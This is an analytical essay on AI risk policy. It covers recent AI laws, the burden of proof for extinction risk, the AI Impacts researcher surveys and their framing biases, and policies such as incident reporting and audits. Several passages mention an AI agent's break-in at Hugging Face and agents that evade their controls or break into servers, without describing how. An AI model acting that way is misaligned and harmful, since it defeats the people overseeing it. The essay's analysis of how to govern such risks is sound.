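If institutions neglect some present harms, they may have more ordinary reasons than distraction by runaway AI. *Brainrot* (2026) asks why companies and academics put so little effort into addressing the loss of skills and the addiction that chatbots may cause. It suggests that companies attend first to what the law already covers, such as discrimination and hate speech, to what affects their profits, and to problems they can identify easily. Damage to mental health is harder to identify than an offensive sentence. The paper says that researchers still need to test these explanations. If they hold up, harms to users such as Adam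 Raine are neglected more because of attention to harms that regulators recognised earlier than because of concern about hypothetical superintelligence.

### What legislatures have passed

If talk of extinction had dominated lawmakers' attention, the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 should mostly address that risk. The list below groups some of the better-known laws by what they target.

| Measure | Target |
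|---|---|
| United States, Take It Down Act (2025) | Publishing sexual images without consent, including deepfakes |
| United Kingdom, Data (Use and Access) Act (2025) | Creating sexual deepfakes of adults without consent |
| European Union, changes to the AI Act (2026) | AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots, including how they respond to suicidal users |
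| Illinois, law on AI therapy (2025) | AI systems that offer psychotherapy |
| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | Services that imitate human company |
| California, ban on AI-only firing | Employers who leave dismissals to software |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk from the largest models |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Severe harm from the largest models |

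Seven of the nine deal with harms that are already happening. The other two are not really about extinction either. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack could do either without any AI escaping control. The one measure aimed directly at runaway AI is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026.

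The list is a selection, and a different one would give a different ratio. It also treats all laws as equal. The Take It Down Act makes platforms remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, while a weaker law might only ask a company to publish a policy. A count of new laws also leaves out rules that are weakened or postponed. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the same European package that banned AI-generated intimate imagery had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. Those duties cover software used in hiring, lending and policing, so the delay probably matters more to people like Trevis Williams than any other entry in the table. The European Commission presented the delay as relief for business and pointed out that the technical standards were late. Protection against a present harm gave way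 to worries about competitiveness, and the companies that wanted the delay were not promoting fear of AI.

Even a complete count could refute only a strong version of the distraction hypothesis, that lawmakers can't deal with present harms while people are talking about extinction. Lawmakers plainly can, since Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 about two weeks apart. A count can't refute the weaker version, that lawmakers would have done more about present harms without such talk, because we don't know what they would have passed without it. They might have passed ten laws on present harms instead of seven, or only four.

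Fear of runaway AI could distort the debate and still speed up laws that the critics want. Mueller (2024), in *The Myth of AGI*, holds that the claim of an extinction risk is "largely responsible for the urgency surrounding AI governance". He regards AGI as an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance", in the words of the subtitle of the paper's journal version, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). But if he is right about the urgency, some of it may have helped to pass laws on deepfakes and chatbots, since a legislator who has promised to do something about AI will find a ban on fake nudes much easier to draft than a plan for superintelligence.

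Some rules can also address both present harms and long-term risks. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* in 2023, Brauner and Chan argued that dealing with AI's present problems could help to prevent extinction. *Noema*'s writers, who reject the fear of extinction, made a similar argument about long-term risks. A duty to report serious incidents would cover both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and an agent that breaks into a server. Such a rule leaves the two sides less to compete for, though they may still disagree about which incidents count as serious.

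The alarm of September 2026 could be used to test the weaker version. It came suddenly, after one resignation, and for reasons unrelated to the progress of bills on deepfakes or wrongful arrests. A researcher could count the hearings, amendments and staff hours that a legislature spent on those subjects in the months before and after, and compare them with the time it spent on an unrelated subject such as road safety. If talk of extinction crowds out present harms in particular, the time spent on deepfakes should fall while the time spent on road safety stays about the same. If both fall, that suggests the alarm took time from other subjects in general. If only deepfakes get more time, that suggests the alarm drew attention to present harms, contrary to what the critics claim.

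## Who should carry the burden of proof?

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about runaway AI before anyone knows how likely it is. A criminal court deals with uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on the prosecutor, and the defendant goes free if she doesn't meet it. In the dispute over AI, each side tends to assume that the other has the burden of proof.

### Big bang, low bar

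Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who co-wrote one of the replies to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial, thinks the heavier burden of proof falls on people who dismiss the danger. His rule, in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observed that we expect people to consider the consequences of their mistakes. Emergency doctors test many people for heart attacks who turn out not to be having one, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go in order to convict fewer innocent ones. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a threat to the whole species would be far worse than wrongly worrying about one.

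His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned managers six months earlier that the seals could fail. The day before the launch they argued for hours against flying in freezing weather. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

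NASA's management told the commission investigating the accident that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in catastrophic failure. The chance of at least two such failures was about 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

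Price wants a stricter standard for AI than the shuttle's and suggests that of commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could wipe out humanity. The comparison is loose because it isn't clear what would count as a flight for AI. If each new generation of models counts as one, fifty generations at that limit would carry a total risk of 1 in 200,000.

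The arithmetic behind the rule is expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. For a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, it works out like this:

| Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 1 in 10 billion | Less than one |

The figure of 80 million deaths in the first case is for comparing this danger with others. It isn't a prediction of the death toll, since either everyone dies or the catastrophe doesn't happen.

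Price also asks whether people who dismiss the risk have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose a critic is 99% sure that runaway AI is impossible, but puts the chance of extinction at 10% if she is wrong. Her beliefs imply an extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times Price's limit. To meet that limit, she would have to be 99.9999% sure, and few people can honestly claim that much certainty about a question on which specialists disagree.

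### Pascal's mugging

A rule like this, which multiplies probabilities by losses, is open to abuse by anyone who threatens a large enough loss. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic to kill a trillion people. You don't believe him, but he can always name a number big enough to outweigh your disbelief, and if you followed the rule strictly, you would have to hand over your wallet.

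Price considers this a reasonable objection to his rule in general, and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

That only works if the claims deserve some trust, since the mugger could also claim a 10% chance. Unlike the mugger, people such as Stuart Russell, whom Price cites, know the field and give arguments that others can check. The mugging problem also returns if we count people who haven't been born. If humanity's future could contain 10 quadrillion lives, even a 1 in 10 billion risk of extinction means an expected loss of a million lives, and almost any precaution looks worthwhile. But the argument for taking a 1% risk seriously doesn't depend on future people, because that risk already means 80 million expected deaths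 among the living.

### What researchers say when asked

The best-known source of the claimed probabilities is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its staff write to everyone they can reach who has published in leading AI venues, and pay them to answer. In the main question, respondents estimate the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 but ran it in December 2024, a year and a half before the Hugging Face break-in.

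The table combines figures from three sources: AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods; Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart's peer-reviewed journal article on the 2023 round; and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest round.

| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Replies | 2,778 (15%) | 2,052 (10%) |
| Median answer to the main question | 5% | 10% |
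| Mean answer to the main question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 38–51%, depending on wording | 51%, all wordings combined |

In the latest round, AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median that far.

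The answers also varied widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". For some purposes the disagreement matters less than he suggests. An answer of 1% is still 100,000 times Price's limit. One of Hanania's readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy of greatly reducing that chance.

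### Framing and self-selection

The answers depend on how AI Impacts words the question, an effect called framing. In 2023 some respondents, chosen at random, got a version that asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for catastrophes from AI of any kind. The two medians can't both be accurate, because the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. No individual gave contradictory answers, since each person saw only one version. Forecasts of timing shifted even more. In the latest round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and even odds that every occupation could be automated by 2098.

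The largest framing effect comes from a different study, which AI Impacts discusses. Researchers first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower. The same drop would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million, which is below Price's limit. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed this only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Her reply is sensible, but a change of format can move an answer across the limit, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure.

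Self-selection is the other common complaint, because people who worry about extinction may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The effect can be strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate before an event at Harvard was in the 40–60% range, against 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023, though the organisers had also changed the question slightly. The nonprofit Palisade Research recently published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits the sample isn't representative, since it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say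 were more likely to agree to an interview.

AI Impacts did more to prevent this. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a worried minority can't have produced that figure by answering in large numbers. But this result also makes the figure less useful as a forecast, because people who had hardly considered the subject gave much the same answer as everyone else.

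Nine out of ten people invited to the latest round didn't reply. If all of them put the risk below 10%, only about 5% of the researchers invited would put it at 10% or higher. That is very unlikely, but the replies alone can't rule it out. Nonresponse may also have introduced some bias that made the estimates too low, because in 2023 researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to answer, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk.

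Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the framing of the questions promotes the fear they are supposed to measure. This might explain why people worry more about extinction when asked about it. Portfolio cites another study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one. The two surveys' results are compatible. Even in the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, while 46% were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals.

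### Probabilities of what?

The AI Impacts figures can't go directly into the expected-loss table, because "severe disempowerment" might leave most people alive. Grace says it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. If extinction accounts for a tenth of the 10%, the expected deaths from extinction are 80 million, not 800 million.

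Other surveys use even broader definitions. The 272 specialists who rated AI risks for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or over $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

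Campaigners sometimes present such figures together as if they measured the same thing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a global halt, cites Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Dario Amodei's 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong", though neither phrase necessarily means that everyone dies.

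### Do the numbers have any basis?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and government. The third is to rely on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call guessing.

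The guesses vary widely. The 0.38% that *The Irish Times* cited was the median among practised forecasters in a tournament in late 2022. The median among the tournament's AI experts was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people on either side changed their minds.

A forecaster's track record can't settle who is right, because it is almost useless for judging very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never says less than 1%. She would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that she is worse under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another. They also suspect that estimates tend to be too high, because people who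 believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and because in some circles a high estimate shows commitment to the cause.

Shendruk (2026) similarly complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that Hubinger's "more than 10%" sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. She is right that it isn't a measurement. Price answers that the difference from engineering is one of degree, since nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either. But the difference is large, because Boisjoly's colleagues could inspect seals from earlier flights, while nobody can inspect a superintelligence.

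Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports giving no probability estimate, which is different from giving a low one, though their own comparison makes the two easy to confuse. They say that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, we would rightly ignore them. We would, but we would still think a landing very unlikely because of everything else we know. What we know about AI is less reassuring, because well-funded companies are trying to build the systems in question.

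They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This is a judgment about how likely the catastrophe is under different policies, a kind of judgment their essay calls unreliable. A reader commented that uncertainty "cuts both ways".

Readers of both essays pointed out another way low forecasts can mislead policymakers. Some forecasters may give a low chance of disaster because they expect governments to regulate AI. If governments then decide not to regulate because the number is low, they remove the reason it was low. That would be like calling off a mission to deflect an asteroid because everyone expects the mission to succeed.

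### Failed catastrophes as evidence

If nothing resembles extinction by AI, one might look instead at how earlier predictions of catastrophe turned out. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, does this in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. In the early 1970s people said the earth couldn't support 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. Lewis also mentions someone who predicted in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, whereas Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years.

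The pandemic is a poor example because the prediction was much closer to the truth than Lewis suggests. Seven million is roughly the number of deaths that countries reported, while the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The famine example is better, but researchers, some of whom took the warnings seriously, helped avert famine by breeding wheat and rice that yielded far more.

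Lewis exempts only nuclear war from his list of imaginary catastrophes. He accepts that it posed a real existential threat and that dismantling weapons reduced it. Yet people have warned of nuclear war since 1945 and it hasn't happened, so by the test he applies to the other predictions it belongs on the list. He exempts it because he can describe how it would work, with thousands of warheads on missiles that arrive in under 40 minutes. That is a good reason, and it means a prediction should be judged by its mechanism rather than by how many others failed. But Lewis doesn't examine the proposed mechanism for runaway AI. He writes that the question isn't whether the people warning of extinction are right, "since they are not".

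### What precaution costs

Lewis also argues that frightened governments make bad law. He thinks rules for responsible AI could stifle economies and hurt the less well-off more than elites. His main example is the old fear that machines will destroy jobs, which has little to do with extinction. He doesn't estimate how much harm the rules would do.

A precaution against a rare disaster can cause steady deaths that attract little notice. Germany, for example, began closing its nuclear power stations faster after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by the fossil-fuel power stations that replaced them.

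Halting AI could do the same if it delays medical discoveries. It could also concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that letting only a few approved companies build advanced AI would make society depend on them. People who fear runaway AI can't dismiss this risk, because many of the same experts fear concentrated power too. According to IDM, the MIT panel named the centralisation of power among its top concerns more often than any risk except weapons and cyberattacks.

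These costs fit into Price's arithmetic. A precaution is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of the precaution. Suppose it would remove a tenth of the risk of losing 8 billion lives. If its cost is equivalent to 100 lives, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 1 in 8 million. If it delays treatments that would have saved a million people, *p* has to be above 1 in 800. The burden of proof therefore depends on the policy. Price's very low bar is right for deciding whether to study a danger, since study is cheap, but it is too low for deciding whether to stop an industry.

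If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, *r* is negative. No value of *p* can then justify the restrictions, and a high value makes them look even worse. Supporters of the restrictions therefore need to defend an estimate of *r* as well as *p*, but the surveys of researchers cover only *p*.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions because they hold that in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In a footnote, they say they don't examine why risk estimates might be too low, because the people calling for restrictions have to justify their numbers. This is persuasive as a rule about who must explain a law to the public, but it is a lopsided way to find out how big the risk is, because checking only for reasons an estimate is too high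 will tend to produce one that is too low. The principle also doesn't clearly favour leaving AI companies alone, since the people who would bear the risk haven't agreed to it.

### Policies that don't need an agreed number

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do some good "even if the risk is negligible". Requiring AI developers to report serious incidents would fit that description. Aviation achieved the safety record that Price admires partly by learning from accidents and near misses, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, and a duty to report them might have brought them to somebody who understood them. If developers also reported how many runs went normally, researchers could calculate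 how often agents evade their controls. That would replace some of the guessing about smaller failures, though it wouldn't establish the chance of extinction.

Outside audits independently test both a company's claims about its model and the model's safeguards, so they appeal to skeptics who think the company exaggerates and to people who fear the model. Audits cost money and expose trade secrets, but people don't have to believe in superintelligence to think a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product. More research on AI safety is also popular, with 72% of respondents in the latest AI Impacts survey wanting it.

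Governments could also decide now what evidence would lead them to impose stricter rules later, such as an agent that outside testers repeatedly fail to contain. Skeptics would not have to accept those rules until the evidence arrived, but they would have to say in advance what would change their minds. People who expect fast recursive self-improvement will find this inadequate, because the evidence might come too late to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that problem at the start of their essay, and it is why the two sides can agree on reporting and audits but not on a halt.

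Researchers were evenly divided about the pace of AI development in December 2024. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than at present, 29% the present pace and 34% slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that, in a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have moved after the events of the summer, but some of the gap could be due to framing, because asking which pace makes someone optimistic is different from asking whether to slow down.

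The proposed international agreement would halt the race by binding every relevant company and government. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development altogether. Two people who accept the same 10% chance of catastrophe could still disagree about a halt if one expects it to give safety researchers time and the other expects AI development to move to whichever country or company cheats.
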